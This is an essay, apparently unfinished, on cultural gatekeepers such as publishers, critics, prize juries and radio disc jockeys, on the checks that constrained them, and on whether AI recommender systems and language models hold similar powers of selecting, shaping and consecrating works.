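# AI systems as cultural gatekeepers and the legitimacy of their power

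## What do cultural gatekeepers do?

A cultural gatekeeper is a person, organisation or system that decides which works move on towards an audience. Familiar examples are publishers, film studios, gallery owners, museum curators, critics and prize juries. Sociologists have studied them closely since the 1970s, mostly to find out how artists gain reputations and how audiences form their tastes. Software now does some of the same work. Recommender systems rank songs, films and books for individual users, language models answer questions about what is worth reading, and AI detectors estimate whether a machine made a given text, image or recording. One has to know what powers a publisher or a jury holds before asking whether these systems hold them too, and whether anyone has good reason to accept those powers.

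### From the reject pile to the syllabus

William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies* went through most kinds of gatekeeper before it became a classic. Golding, a schoolmaster, began sending out the typescript in January 1953 under the title *Strangers from Within*. By September most of the major British publishers had turned it down, according to the National Library of Scotland's *William Golding's "Lord of the Flies" is 70*. (Counts of the rejections differ. Smithsonian Magazine's *New Miniseries Brings 'Lord of the Flies' to Television* gives more than 20, a figure from Golding's New York Times obituary.) At Faber and Faber, a professional reader called the book "Rubbish & dull" and recommended rejecting it. Charles Monteith, an editor one month into the job, took it off the reject pile.

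Monteith admired the story of the boys on the island and thought little of the rest. Golding cut an account of a nuclear war, an aerial battle and a naval battle, rewrote the character of Simon at Monteith's suggestion, and accepted a new title from another Faber editor. The book came out in September 1954 to good reviews and what the William Golding website's *Faber and Faber's 90th Anniversary* calls "initially modest sales". Schools later took it up, and it became a regular text for the GCSE, the exam pupils in England take at about sixteen. Golding won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1983.

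The gatekeepers here used at least three powers. The reader and Monteith both used the power of selecting, which is deciding whether a work goes forward, and they made opposite decisions about the same typescript. Monteith then used the power of shaping, which covers anything that changes the work or the way an audience meets it, such as editing, titling, framing a book as a fable or a thriller, and commissioning one kind of book and not another. The examination boards and the Swedish Academy used a third power, which sociologists call consecrating. Without changing the text, they helped to set the novel and its author apart from the many other good novels and novelists of the period.

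Janssen and Verboord (2015), in a review of the research called *Cultural Mediators and Gatekeepers*, divide the work differently, into seven practices: selecting, editing, connecting people, marketing, distributing, evaluating, and censoring or subsidising. They use "gatekeeping" only for selecting, and call those who do any of the seven "mediators". Most of the seven involve selecting, shaping, or both. A bookshop chain selects books when it orders stock, and it also shapes what publishers offer, because they learn what it will take. This mixture is common because gatekeepers tend to guess what the next one will want, without needing to be told. In Janssen and Verboord's example, music publishers rework a song with the next gatekeeper in mind.

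### Too many works and no way to check them first

Cultural gatekeepers exist because people make far more novels, songs and films than any audience can attend to, and because buyers cannot judge a novel before reading it or a film before watching it. In 1972 the sociologist Paul Hirsch built an influential account of the culture industries around this kind of uncertainty. Firms cannot tell which release will succeed, so they put out more titles than they expect to sell, promote a few of them heavily, employ publicity staff, and court the reviewers and broadcasters who stand between them and the public. Coverage from those reviewers and broadcasters is often worth more than advertising because audiences take it to be independent, which gives firms a strong motive to influence it.

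Critics face the same uncertainty, because no instrument measures aesthetic quality and no procedure can prove a review right or wrong. According to Janssen and Verboord, critics instead consider the reputation of the publisher or gallery, earlier reviews of the same artist, what rival outlets have chosen to cover, and the conventions of the genre. A critic who follows these cues is more likely to write a review that other critics take seriously, but one who only follows them never gains a name for independent judgment. The process is circular, since reputation guides the judgments that create reputation. A work that arrives without one therefore starts at a disadvantage that may have little to do with its merits.

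For blockbusters, the amount of coverage affects box office more than whether the reviews are favourable. For art-house films, favourable reviews do raise takings, probably because the people who like such films also read reviews. Critics therefore have the most influence on sales when the audience already shares their tastes and has little other information about what to see.

### Rivals or collaborators

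Gatekeepers affect artists' prestige as well as their sales. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described each art as a cultural field, an arena in which artists, critics and institutions compete over what counts as good work. They often compete for what he called symbolic capital, meaning prestige and recognised authority. Producers at one end of a field make work for the largest possible market, while those at the other make it mainly for fellow producers and a small audience with the training to appreciate it. Success at one end usually hurts a producer's position at the other. A poet with bestseller sales may lose standing among poets, while a composer whom only composers admire may still be a great name in the field.

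Gatekeepers are players in this game as well as referees. When a critic praises a work, Bourdieu wrote, the critic also asserts a "claim to the right to talk about it and judge it". Monteith's career fits the description. Having rescued Golding, he went on to bring Samuel Beckett, Philip Larkin and Seamus Heaney to Faber, among others, and each success made his next judgment weigh more. (It also did wonders for the firm's accounts, so the opposition between prestige and money can relax over a long enough period.)

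In *Art Worlds* (1982), the American sociologist Howard Becker started instead from the observation that many people have to cooperate before a work can exist. A novel needs an editor, a printer, a bookseller and readers who know what a novel is. An "art world" is the network of people whose shared habits make this cooperation possible. Seen this way, Monteith looks more like an uncredited co-producer than a rival for authority.

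Researchers using Bourdieu's picture would ask what a gatekeeper stands to win and from whom, while those using Becker's would ask which other people would have to change their habits for a different decision to stick. This contrast is easy to exaggerate. In *Intellectualization and Art World Development*, a study of American film, Baumann (2001) treats the differences as matters of degree and uses "field" and "world" interchangeably, since Becker also wrote about reputation and Bourdieu also wrote about institutions.

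### What consecration adds to praise

Consecration is the public act or process that sets some works or artists apart as truly worthy, beyond being popular or well reviewed. It is rarer than praise, which reviewers give to a great many works every year. In *Intermédiaires et consecration retrospective*, Braden and Dowd (2014) follow Bourdieu in calling it a rupture that separates rare great works from the more common ones that are "merely good".

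In *Consecration as a Population-Level Phenomenon*, Accominotti (2021) argues that consecration raises the winners' standing through a rupture, a sharp division of a population of candidates into the chosen and the rest. By making this division, an institution asserts that great work can be told from lesser work, and the chosen benefit from that belief. Accominotti distinguishes this from credentialing, in which a respected judge vouches for the winner. A jury of experts that honoured every novelist in a country would vouch for all of them without consecrating any.

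The argument explains some otherwise odd behaviour. The Académie française has forty seats, so it must leave out writers as good as its members in a strong generation, and it still fills the seats in a weak one. The fixed number makes membership a poor measure of merit but keeps the boundary clear. Several American sporting halls of fame have no procedure for expelling anyone, even players whom today's electors would not admit, because an expulsion would suggest that greatness can be lost. Many fields have a single highest honour, because two juries of equal standing would eventually disagree and make greatness look like a matter of opinion. Canons still change, although the institutions that consecrate creators have reason to resist. Braden and Dowd point out that later generations discard revered creators and rediscover neglected ones.

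The Paris art market of the late 1920s provides some evidence for the mechanism. Studies of present-day art markets had failed to find that a gallery's reputation raised its artists' prices, even though dealers and artists are sure that galleries make careers. In *Figures of Purity*, Accominotti (2016) looked instead at which Paris galleries shared which painters. The line around gallery A's group of painters stays clear if gallery B shows only painters whom A also represents, but it blurs if B shows some of them next to painters A did not choose. Measuring value by auction prices, he concluded that galleries raised the value of their artists by keeping these lines clear, rather than by lending them a good name or teaching buyers what to look for.

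Consecration needs coordination, an implication that Accominotti does not quite draw. If rival choosers can blur a line by selecting from both sides of it, the line holds only as long as other galleries, juries and critics respect it, or at least do not cross it too often. If an institution announces a list of the greatest living novelists, but syllabuses, prizes and publishers' choices do not change, the list has not consecrated those novelists.

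An AI system therefore consecrates works if it draws a visible line between the chosen and the rest, the line is the same for everyone, and other people and institutions treat it as settled in their own decisions. Raising a song's audience is not enough, and neither is giving one person a favourable verdict in a private conversation. A score of 8.3 out of 10 is not enough either, unless somebody turns 8.3 into a threshold that others honour. Whether others treat the line as settled is an empirical question. One would look for juries, editors, teachers or buyers whose choices changed after the system's verdict and in its direction.

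It is less clear whether the system would also need standing as a judge, because Accominotti's two accounts differ on this. In the earlier one, the chooser's real authority makes little difference. When François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, he walked alone into the Panthéon, the Paris mausoleum of national heroes, and gained stature from the scene even though his own publicity staff had arranged it. On this account, a ranking program that nobody regards as a critic could consecrate, provided that everyone saw the line it drew and respected it. The later article defines consecration as the work of a third party able to impose legitimate judgments in its field, so the program would first have to earn recognition as a judge.

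### How American film became art

In the early twentieth century, Americans thought of film as popular entertainment, chiefly for the working class. By the 1970s, educated people discussed directors much as they discussed novelists. Baumann attributes part of the change to events outside the industry. Television took away the mass audience, and weekly cinema attendance fell from 90 million in 1945 to 40 million in 1960 and 17.7 million in 1970. Meanwhile, the share of 23-year-olds with a bachelor's degree rose from 4.9 per cent in 1925 to 24.9 per cent in 1975, producing filmgoers who had higher status and more interest in criticism. Within the film world, enthusiasts founded festivals and university courses. People also needed reasons to call a film art, and critics largely supplied them.

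Baumann sampled 468 film reviews from the New York Times, the New Yorker and Time, taking twelve from each publication every fifth year from 1925 to 1985. He took most of his "high art" words from 1925 reviews of classical music and painting, so that modern ideas of critical language would not bias the count towards later years. The words included "genius", "master", "brilliant" and "art" itself. A second group, including "irony", "metaphor" and "symbol", covered the language of textual analysis. He also recorded eight critical techniques, such as naming the director, comparing the film with others, interpreting its message, and faulting it for being too easy to enjoy.

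| Year | Average words per review | Art and critical terms per 1,000 words | Reviews that interpret the film | Reviews using three or more techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 337 | 1.6 | 3% | 8% |
| 1940 | 339 | 0.4 | 17% | 6% |
| 1955 | 397 | 0.8 | 14% | 11% |
| 1960 | 451 | 1.9 | 42% | 31% |
| 1970 | 898 | 3.3 | 69% | 58% |
| 1980 | 1,132 | 2.5 | 69% | 81% |
| 1985 | 950 | 2.3 | 56% | 50% |

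The change came around 1960, when critics began to write about films the way they already wrote about novels. Film reviews used 1.4 of these terms per 1,000 words in 1935 and 3.3 in 1970, so longer reviews do not explain the change. Over the same years, the rate in book reviews in the same three publications fell from 3.4 to 2.6, so reviewers in general had not become more highbrow.

To check whether the reviews had changed because films had got better, Baumann found 20 films made before 1950, including *Casablanca* and *Modern Times*, that critics had reviewed both on release and again after 1960. Only 20 per cent of the first reviews used three or more of the techniques, against 75 per cent of the later ones. The share that interpreted the film rose from 30 to 85 per cent. The films were the same, so the critics had changed, and he concludes that they were influencing opinion and not just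 reflecting it.

I would not put too much weight on those 20 films, one might fairly object, because they are survivors.

Most of the films were reviewed again because of a festival or an anniversary, and a critic writing about a film that has lasted thirty years is likely to use grander language than one who has to file on opening night. Baumann grants that he cannot prove that films in general did not become more artistic, but the sample shows that a film's content cannot by itself determine how critics write about it.

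*Critical Discourse and the Cultural Consecration of American Films* (2004), by Michael Patrick Allen and Anne Lincoln, follows 1,277 individual films released from 1929 to 1991 to see which later entered the National Film Registry, the Library of Congress's list of films to preserve, or the American Film Institute's list of the greatest American films. Both lists make the kind of break described above, because a film is either on a list or not. According to Accominotti's summary, films that received more recognition on release from critics, the film profession and the public were more likely to be consecrated decades later. Janssen and Verboord review the study alongside others on literature, music and the visual arts, and conclude that recognition from critics matters especially.

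The finding has two possible explanations, which the study's design cannot fully separate. Early critics and later selectors may have responded to the same qualities in the films. Or the early verdicts may have kept certain films in print, in repertory and in conversation, so that later selectors chose from films that earlier gatekeepers had favored. Both explanations are probably partly true. In either case, consecration depends heavily on the written record of past judgments.

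### Two kinds of system and two kinds of legitimacy

In 2015 Janssen and Verboord described audiences turning away from institutional experts and towards the ratings and advice of other internet users. Recommender systems also rely on other users' responses. They are software that ranks items for each user by predicting what that user will choose, finish or like, using data on behaviour such as which songs people played to the end and which films they abandoned. In a common design, a training procedure turns these data into a numerical description of every user and every item, and adjusts the descriptions until they predict the recorded choices well. When someone opens the service, the software scores each available item by comparing its description with that person's, then sorts the items by score. The company that runs the service decides what the score should predict, and a system built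 to predict clicks will order the same catalogue differently from one built to predict finished films.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes prose. During training, it predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Developers then train it further, for instance on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. To produce an answer, the model computes the probability of each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. If a user asks which of two novels is better, the model produces its verdict in the same way, and the verdict can change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next.

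People may come to accept either kind of system as a guide to culture, and "legitimacy" can refer to that acceptance. A power has perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if it is justified, whether or not people accept it. The sociology of culture deals almost entirely with perceived legitimacy. Janssen and Verboord trace a critic's authority to past evaluations that other experts adopted and audiences trusted, which explains how critics gain acceptance but not whether they deserve it. A power can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, readers may revere a prize whose jurors sell their votes, and ignore a scrupulous jury they have never heard of. A survey can measure whether listeners trust a playlist, but deciding whether the company behind it ought to have that influence requires argument. Theories of legitimacy differ over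 which reasons would settle the question.

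## What kept critics, editors and curators in check?

Most of the pressures that limited cultural gatekeepers were forms of accountability, plurality or contestation. They operated even though critics are not elected and courts do not order publishers to accept novels. Accountability is a gatekeeper's duty to give reasons to someone who can penalise them for bad decisions. Plurality is the existence of several independent gatekeepers with different standards, which narrowly saved Golding's novel. Contestation covers the ways artists, audiences or rivals can challenge a decision and perhaps change it. Sceptics say these checks were weak, took decades to work and mainly protected insiders. Much of this criticism is right, though it applies more to accountability than to plurality.

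### The reviewer's signature

Readers of a signed review can judge its writer as well as the book. They can check the reasons against the novel, and Janssen and Verboord note that critics risk their own standing with every verdict because they deliver it in public. For *Legitimate judgment in art, the scientific world reversed?* (2013), the sociologist Phillipa Chong asked 30 reviewers from major American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, how they cope with this. The reviewers accepted that taste is subjective, and they used various routines to get some distance from their own reactions before turning them into a judgment.

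Chong spoke to 40 fiction critics for her book *Inside the Critics' Circle*. In *Author Interview* (2020), she explains that many of them read a novel first as an ordinary reader would (one called this a "civilian" reading) and then again to analyse it. They also feel bound to defend a verdict with conventional criteria and representative excerpts. All 40 had seen other critics contradict them in print. One had savaged a novel that went on to win the Booker Prize. Another had praised a book that other reviewers loathed, and was still embarrassed more than ten years later. Signing a review does therefore expose critics to embarrassment, but for disagreeing with other critics, which is not the same as being wrong.

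Reviewers also risk retaliation for being harsh. Many are novelists themselves and may later be up for prizes. One critic told Chong that a novelist who gets a bad review may later sit on a prize jury, and "they're not going to vote for your ass." A few critics were willing to write scathing reviews, but the vast majority preferred to mute their criticism. They filled the space with plot summary or the author's career, or dwelt on what other readers might enjoy. Authors, who wanted praise, were better placed to punish a reviewer than readers, who wanted the truth.

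Anonymity would remove that fear, but it would also make the reviewer unaccountable. The Times Literary Supplement in London printed unsigned reviews until 1974, when a new editor, John Gross, ended the practice. An anonymous reviewer could be frank about a powerful author, but could just as easily overpraise a friend or settle a score.

A review, signed or not, explains only the last in a chain of decisions. Editors first choose which books to cover, and Chong found that they do this less by looking for the best books than by considering the buzz around an author and whether they can think of a suitable critic. A novelist whose book is not reviewed receives no reasons and has no named person to argue with. In *Beyond the Code*, Acord (2009) watched curators put together exhibitions at two elite European centres for contemporary art and interviewed 35 other curatorial professionals. Curators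 wrote plans and explanatory texts in advance, then changed their minds once the works were in the room. The text on a gallery wall may therefore also be a poor guide to why a work hangs where it does.

Newspaper book reviewing had shrunk by 2022. The Nation's *What Happened to Newspaper Book Reviewing?* reported that only one American newspaper had a stand-alone book review and that the country had no more than a dozen staff critics. Freelancers wrote most of the remaining reviews, and a novelist who reviews freelance has more to fear from other novelists than a salaried critic does.

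### Reasons behind a closed door

Jurors justify their choices to each other before announcing them, but confidentiality usually prevents researchers from observing these discussions. The fullest account of such discussions comes from interviews with scholars who award research fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. Like literary jurors, they face many strong candidates and have no agreed measure of quality. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) draws on 81 interviews with panellists, chairs and programme officers from 12 panels in five American competitions, mostly conducted within weeks of the decisions.

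The panellists followed unwritten customs. They deferred to whoever knew the field and judged each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. One historian described wanting to challenge a colleague on Russia, until the colleague said that the proposal was banal and that eleven books on the subject already existed in Russian. The historian couldn't check this and gave way. Such customs let a panel from several disciplines reach agreement, but they can make a candidate's success depend on one person's word.

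Panellists also watched for conflicts of interest. A historian stayed out of the discussion of his favourite proposal because the applicant had quoted him at length and had done some independent work with him. Others disclosed that they knew an applicant's supervisor, although no rule required them to. One panel chair said that his programme almost always excluded people from the most powerful universities in the field, such as Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Chicago. Another recalled that his panel had firmly rejected a student whom the president of the funding agency called his best in 25 years.

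Some of this restraint was real. Panellists tended to be hardest on proposals from their own discipline, because they could see the flaws. One man calculated that he had been scoring anthropology and history too low and told the meeting so. But people showed restraint more readily when they had little to lose. Historians, whose field won many awards, could be severe with other historians, while colleagues described two philosophers, whose field won few, as very eager to see philosophy on the list.

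Every panellist interviewed believed that the panels had chosen well. This is good evidence that panellists saw the panels as legitimate, but almost no evidence about the quality of their choices, since the researchers did not interview the people they turned down. A writer on the blog Printculture, responding to Lamont's later book on the same panels, objected that "we've all seen instances of manipulation" in collective decisions of this kind. In Lamont's own account, the customs both restrain panellists and help them believe in the result.

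The design of a panel can make some manipulation less likely. *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels* (Lamont and Guetzkow, 2016) compares the American panels with four at the Academy of Finland. Panellists seemed to trade votes less often when they rated proposals than when they ranked them, probably because one proposal can rise in a ranking only if another falls. They also traded less when they gave advice than when they made the decision. Even on a well-designed panel, though, panellists give their reasons to colleagues, who can withhold their trust, but seldom to applicants, who might dispute those reasons.

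### Payola and the right to know who is paying

Reviewers and panellists largely policed themselves, but in American radio the government eventually tried to police disc jockeys. In the 1950s, disc jockeys decided which records millions of people heard, and record companies paid many of them for airplay without the audience's knowledge, a practice the trade called payola. *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting* (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004) traces the practice to the sheet-music business of the 1800s. It grew rapidly when stations turned to recorded music and new independent labels began to compete with the established companies. Promoters paid from a few dollars to several hundred for a song, and some disc jockeys more than doubled their salaries.

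In October 1959 the president of a songwriters' guild complained to a House subcommittee that was already investigating rigged television quiz shows. The hearings that followed made payola a national story. According to Performing Songwriter's *Alan Freed and the Radio Payola Scandal*, 335 disc jockeys admitted receiving payments. The Federal Trade Commission filed complaints against at least 103 record companies. Stations fired disc jockeys or made them sign affidavits.

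In 1960 Congress amended the Communications Act, which already required stations to name the sponsor of anything they broadcast for payment. The amendment also required the people who made the programmes to disclose payments, so a disc jockey who took money for airplay had to tell the station, which had to tell its listeners. Paid airplay remained legal if it was disclosed. Someone who conceals a payment now risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

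Broadcasters strongly influenced the details of the rules. In March 1960 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said that stations would have to make an on-air announcement even for records they had only received free. Stations protested that they would have to interrupt the music constantly. Lawyers from the broadcasters' association and the three networks then helped a House committee draft an exemption for the routine use of free records, which Congress passed. When the FCC wrote the detailed rules over the next three years, it received fourteen formal comments, nine from the industry and five from members of Congress. The FCC was not a strict regulator to begin with. Commissioners had accepted Thanksgiving turkeys and colour televisions from stations they licensed, and the chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in March 1960 after Congress learned that he had lied about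 his contacts with a broadcasting company.

The law also did not cover the conduct of the most powerful man to testify, Dick Clark, host of the television show *American Bandstand*. He reportedly had connections with nineteen music companies. He took no money from outside firms to play their songs, but he profited when records he featured and had a stake in sold well. Committee investigators concluded that he had pushed such songs, though rival statisticians disputed the evidence. His network, ABC, made him sell his music holdings, but his career continued. The disc jockey Alan Freed lost his career, and HISTORY.com's *Dick Clark survives the Payola scandal* (2009) calls him the scandal's biggest casualty. In 1961 the FCC proposed that broadcasters also disclose their own financial interests. Industry lawyers asked whether a station would have to disclose its janitor's telephone shares every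 time a comedian pretended to make a call, and the FCC dropped the proposal.

It is unclear whether the crackdown on payola protected listeners or the older music business. Part of the pressure came from ASCAP, which collected royalties for songwriters. Its younger rival, BMI, represented many of the racially mixed writers of rhythm and blues and rock 'n' roll. By the mid-1950s BMI's singles outnumbered ASCAP's by almost two to one, and ASCAP blamed payola. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2015), independent producers had paid disc jockeys to play daring new music that might otherwise have gone unheard, so payola could help newcomers reach an audience. In *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, Reidel (2010) cites economists, beginning with Ronald Coase, who consider such payments largely harmless. He also asks why a songwriter should not buy airtime for a song when a hamburger chain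 can buy it for an advertisement.

These arguments show that the accusers had selfish motives and that payola sometimes helped outsiders, but they are less persuasive as a defence of secrecy. Listeners can tell that a hamburger advertisement is an advertisement, whereas in 1958 they took a disc jockey's enthusiasm for his own judgment. An unknown band could also have bought its airtime openly. The reform's worst side effect was that station managers took the choice of records away from disc jockeys and imposed central playlists, which left fewer people choosing. Some observers credit this change with the rise of Top 40 radio.

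Payola continued more discreetly, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The FCC's enforcement notice *Covert Manipulation of Radio Airplay Based on Artist Participation in Promotions* (2025) warned stations against offering more airplay to musicians who performed free or cheaply at station events without disclosing the deal. It added that a station whose playlist feeds the record charts may need to do more than collect signed promises from its staff. The largest owner of American radio stations then settled an investigation into such allegations by agreeing to rigorous disclosure procedures, according to Reuters' *iHeart agrees to resolve US probe into airplay practices* (2026). Coats (2026), in *iHeartMedia Settles FCC Payola Probe Over Free Artist Sets*, reports that the settlement carried no fine and no admission of guilt. The duty to disclose still stands sixty-six years after the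 law was passed, and its enforcement still depends on the regulator's willingness to act.

### How Paris outgrew its jury

A painter in mid-nineteenth-century Paris had little hope of a career without the Salon, the state's public exhibition. Members of the Academy of Fine Arts dominated its jury, which in 1863 rejected more than half of some 5,000 works. After artists complained, Napoleon III ordered a second exhibition, the Salon des Refusés, where the public could judge the rejected works for itself. Several hundred artists withdrew their work, some of them afraid of offending a jury they would face again. Those who exhibited included Édouard Manet, with *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, and James McNeill Whistler.

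The public came in crowds and laughed. The emperor may have meant the exhibition as a way to appeal the jury's decisions, but most visitors agreed with the jury. Because of the protest, artists elected three quarters of the jurors from the following year, although at first only those who had already won medals or honours could vote. Paul Cézanne, whom the Salon kept rejecting, wrote to the director of fine arts in 1866 to ask for another Salon des Refusés. He would not accept the "illegitimate judgment" of colleagues whom he had not asked to judge him. An official noted on the letter that the first experiment had been beneath the dignity of art and that nobody would repeat it.

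The jury lost its power anyway. *Canvases and Careers* (1965), by the American sociologists Harrison and Cynthia White, argues that the academic system failed mainly because it had too many painters to support. The Whites estimated that by mid-century about 3,000 recognised male painters worked in the Paris area and another 1,000 in the provinces, and that together they produced about 200,000 respectable canvases every decade. The Salon could judge single pictures and award medals, but it could not find buyers for that many or give the painters a steady living. Dealers could, because they bought an artist's work in quantity, showed it repeatedly, and had good reason to promote painters whose pictures they had in stock. Critics publicised the work and taught buyers how to look at unfamiliar painting. The Whites called this the dealer-critic system.

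In 1872 the dealer Paul Durand-Ruel bought nearly two dozen of Manet's paintings for 35,000 francs. Two years later the group that a mocking critic named the Impressionists held its own exhibition without a jury. It drew about 3,500 visitors, compared with the Salon's hundreds of thousands, but the group held seven more exhibitions by 1886. The economist David Galenson and the art historian Robert Jensen argue in *Careers and Canvases* (2002) that the Whites gave dealers too much credit too early. In their view, the artists' own group shows broke the Salon's monopoly on serious exhibition, and a competitive market for new art emerged only in the early twentieth century. Both accounts attribute the jury's decline to rivals it could not control, but they differ over who those rivals were.

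A painter rejected by one gatekeeper could now try another with independent funding and standards. This protected painters better than any duty to give reasons, but it worked slowly. Manet's *Olympia* scandalised the Salon in 1865 and reached the Louvre only in 1907, 24 years after his death. Dealers also had interests of their own because, unlike juries, they owned the pictures.

Small magazines did for literature some of what independent exhibitions did for painting. *The Little Review*, which Margaret Anderson and Jane Heap edited in New York, began to serialise James Joyce's *Ulysses* in 1918, when no established publisher would take it. A court convicted the two editors of obscenity in 1921, and a Paris bookshop published the novel the next year. Joyce needed an alternative to commercial publishers that was also beyond the reach of the American courts.

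Prizes have tried to build some of this variety into a single institution by changing the judges. The Booker Prize appoints a new panel every year, so no one panel's taste dominates for long. But each novel is eligible for only one year, so only one panel judges it. By contrast, the Swedish Academy, which chooses the Nobel laureates in literature, appoints its members for life. In 2018 several members withdrew over a scandal involving sexual assault, leaked names of prize winners and a member's financial ties to a club that the Academy supported, though they could not formally resign until the king changed the statutes. The Academy postponed that year's prize.

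### Prizes that thrive on complaint

The literary scholar James English doubted that public protest, seemingly the most direct check on a jury, weakens prizes at all. In *The Economy of Prestige* (2005), he argued that scandal helps to sustain them. People who complain that the wrong book won imply that a better jury would have chosen the right one. They thereby defend the belief on which every prize depends, that artistic value is real and that someone can recognise it. They also give the prize free publicity.

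The Booker is his best example. When John Berger won in 1972, he used his speech to attack the sponsor, Booker McConnell, for its long exploitation of the Caribbean, and he gave half of his £5,000 to the British Black Panthers. The sponsor suffered an unpleasant evening. The prize gained attention that it had struggled to attract in its first years, and its organisers came to see the uses of a good row. In 1980 Anthony Burgess refused to attend unless he knew beforehand that he had won, and the newspapers had a duel between two famous novelists to report. (Golding won.)

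English explains well why protests so seldom destroy a prize, but they can still change its decisions. In January 1988, 48 Black writers and critics published a statement in the New York Times Book Review deploring that Toni Morrison had never won the National Book Award or the Pulitzer Prize. *Beloved* won the Pulitzer a few weeks later. Nobody can show that the statement changed the decision, and the novel deserved the prize on its merits. Even if the statement did change the decision, the result fits English's theory, because the protesters treated the Pulitzer as an honour worth having and the award to Morrison added to its prestige.

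### Changing who votes

Protest has had its clearest effects where it changed who voted. For the 2015 and 2016 Oscars, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences nominated twenty actors each year, and all forty nominees were white. April Reign, a lawyer and writer, had started the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite after the first list. The Los Angeles Times had found in 2012 that the Academy's members, who choose the nominees, were 94 per cent white and 77 per cent male, with a median age of 62.

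In January 2016 the Academy promised to double the number of women and of members from under-represented ethnic groups by 2020. It also ended automatic voting for life, so that some members who had left the industry long ago would lose their votes. By 2020 it had 3,179 women, up from 1,446, and 1,787 members from under-represented ethnic and racial groups, up from 554. Women were still only about a third of members, and the under-represented groups about a fifth, because most existing members stayed and the total membership grew.

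The nominations changed less steadily. *Moonlight*, a film about a gay Black man growing up in Miami, won best picture in 2017. In 2020, with the membership targets nearly met, only one of the twenty acting nominees was a person of colour. A year later there were nine. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the new members, because twenty nominations a year is a small sample and voters can choose only from films that studios have already agreed to finance. The Academy changed who voted on the awards but left the earlier decisions about which films to make to other people.

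The British magazine *Sight and Sound* has asked critics to name the greatest films once a decade since 1952. *Citizen Kane* won five times in a row, the last in 2002, when 145 critics voted. The magazine then invited many more people, including critics who wrote online. *Vertigo* won in 2012, with 846 people voting, and Chantal Akerman's *Jeanne Dielman, 23 quai du Commerce, 1080 Bruxelles* (1975) won in 2022, with 1,639. Akerman's film had ranked around thirty-fifth in 2012 and was the first by a woman to win. Between those two polls, films directed or co-directed by women rose from two of the top hundred to eleven, and films by Black directors from one to seven.

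The screenwriter and director Paul Schrader, who admired *Jeanne Dielman*, called the result a "politically correct rejiggering". He had a point about how it came about, since the organisers changed the voters and the result changed. But someone had chosen the earlier voters too, and a list drawn up by 145 invited critics is no more the natural verdict of history than one drawn up by 1,639. Critics may also have changed their minds, and separating that from the effect of new voters would require comparing the ballots of people who voted both times. A separate poll of film directors in 2022 put the film joint fourth, so the new critics were not its only admirers.

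The poll has an advantage over most prizes because its organisers expect to revise the list. Even so, Akerman's film took 47 years to reach first place, and she died in 2015, before it got there.

### Who stayed outside

All these checks worked best for people who already had some access to cultural institutions. Cézanne could write to the director of fine arts, but women could not enrol at the state's École des Beaux-Arts until 1897. Criticism was little more open. In *The end of the critic and the rise of the new gatekeepers*, Dammann and Schellekens recall that a small number of mostly white, male critics once had the power to make or break reputations.

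VIDA, an American organisation of women writers, published its first counts of men and women in literary magazines for 2010. That year the New York Review of Books reviewed 306 male authors and 59 female ones. The figures at the Times Literary Supplement were 1,036 and 330, and at the New York Times Book Review 524 and 283. Some editors replied that they could review only what publishers sent them. Ruth Franklin, a critic at the New Republic, went through the catalogues of thirteen publishers and found that most of them did publish far more men than women, which put part of the blame on publishers but did not excuse the review editors.

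The reviewers' own scruples made matters worse in at least one respect, by leaving editors with fewer people willing to review books by women. Chong found that some critics, mostly women, asked not to review these books, especially first novels, because they knew how hard it was for women to get published and did not want to add a bad review. Most of the other critics she interviewed thought diversity was outside their job, since an editor had hired them to judge one book fairly. Lamont and Guetzkow report that members of the American fellowship panels also gave much more weight to spreading awards across universities and disciplines than to gender or race.

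The gaps by race and class were at least as wide. Richard Jean So and Gus Wezerek reported in the New York Times in 2020 that white authors had written 95 per cent of a sample of 7,124 widely read English-language novels released by major publishers between 1950 and 2018. In Britain, the 2018 report *Panic!*, by Orian Brook, Dave O'Brien and Mark Taylor, found that people from working-class families held about 13 per cent of jobs in publishing but made up about a third of the population.

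Counts like these show that several gatekeepers can share a prejudice, but not how much of the gap gatekeepers caused, because they leave out people who never wrote a novel or never submitted one. Having many gatekeepers protects an unusual writer only if they differ in the way that matters to that writer. Twenty publishers with the same education and the same friends may give that writer fewer than twenty independent chances.

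Publicly counting male and female contributors was a modest check on editors. VIDA's count for 2013 showed that the Paris Review had gone from a large majority of male contributors to near parity in a single year. At the New York Review of Books, about four in five reviewers were still men. Both magazines faced the same publicity, and its effect depended on whether an editor cared.

Gatekeepers' power had limits even before the internet. Frey's *The Permanent Crisis of Film Criticism* finds that critics in France, Germany, Britain and the United States have worried about challenges to their authority since the profession began. But this anxiety did little by itself to widen access. The larger changes came when rejected artists found other backers or when an institution let new people vote, and both took years of effort by people the existing system had served badly. Each check also depended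 on particular conditions and usually failed where one of them was missing.

| Check | Conditions it relied on | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reviews | An identifiable judge, public reasons, a reputation to lose | Reviewers feared the authors they judged, and ignored books got no reasons |
| Panel debate and recusal | An identifiable judge, a reputation to lose among colleagues | The reasons stayed in the room |
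| Disclosure of payments | An identifiable judge, public reasons, a regulator willing to act | Exemptions, hidden ownership and weak enforcement |
| Rival exhibitions, dealers and small magazines | Independent rivals, time for revision | Rivals shared the same prejudices or had money at stake |
| Rotating juries | Turnover of judges | Each book got only one panel |
| Protests and public counts | An identifiable judge, a reputation to lose | Publicity strengthened the prize, or editors did not mind |
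| Wider electorates | Turnover of judges, time for revision | Earlier gates stayed as they were |

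## How do recommender systems decide which works are seen?

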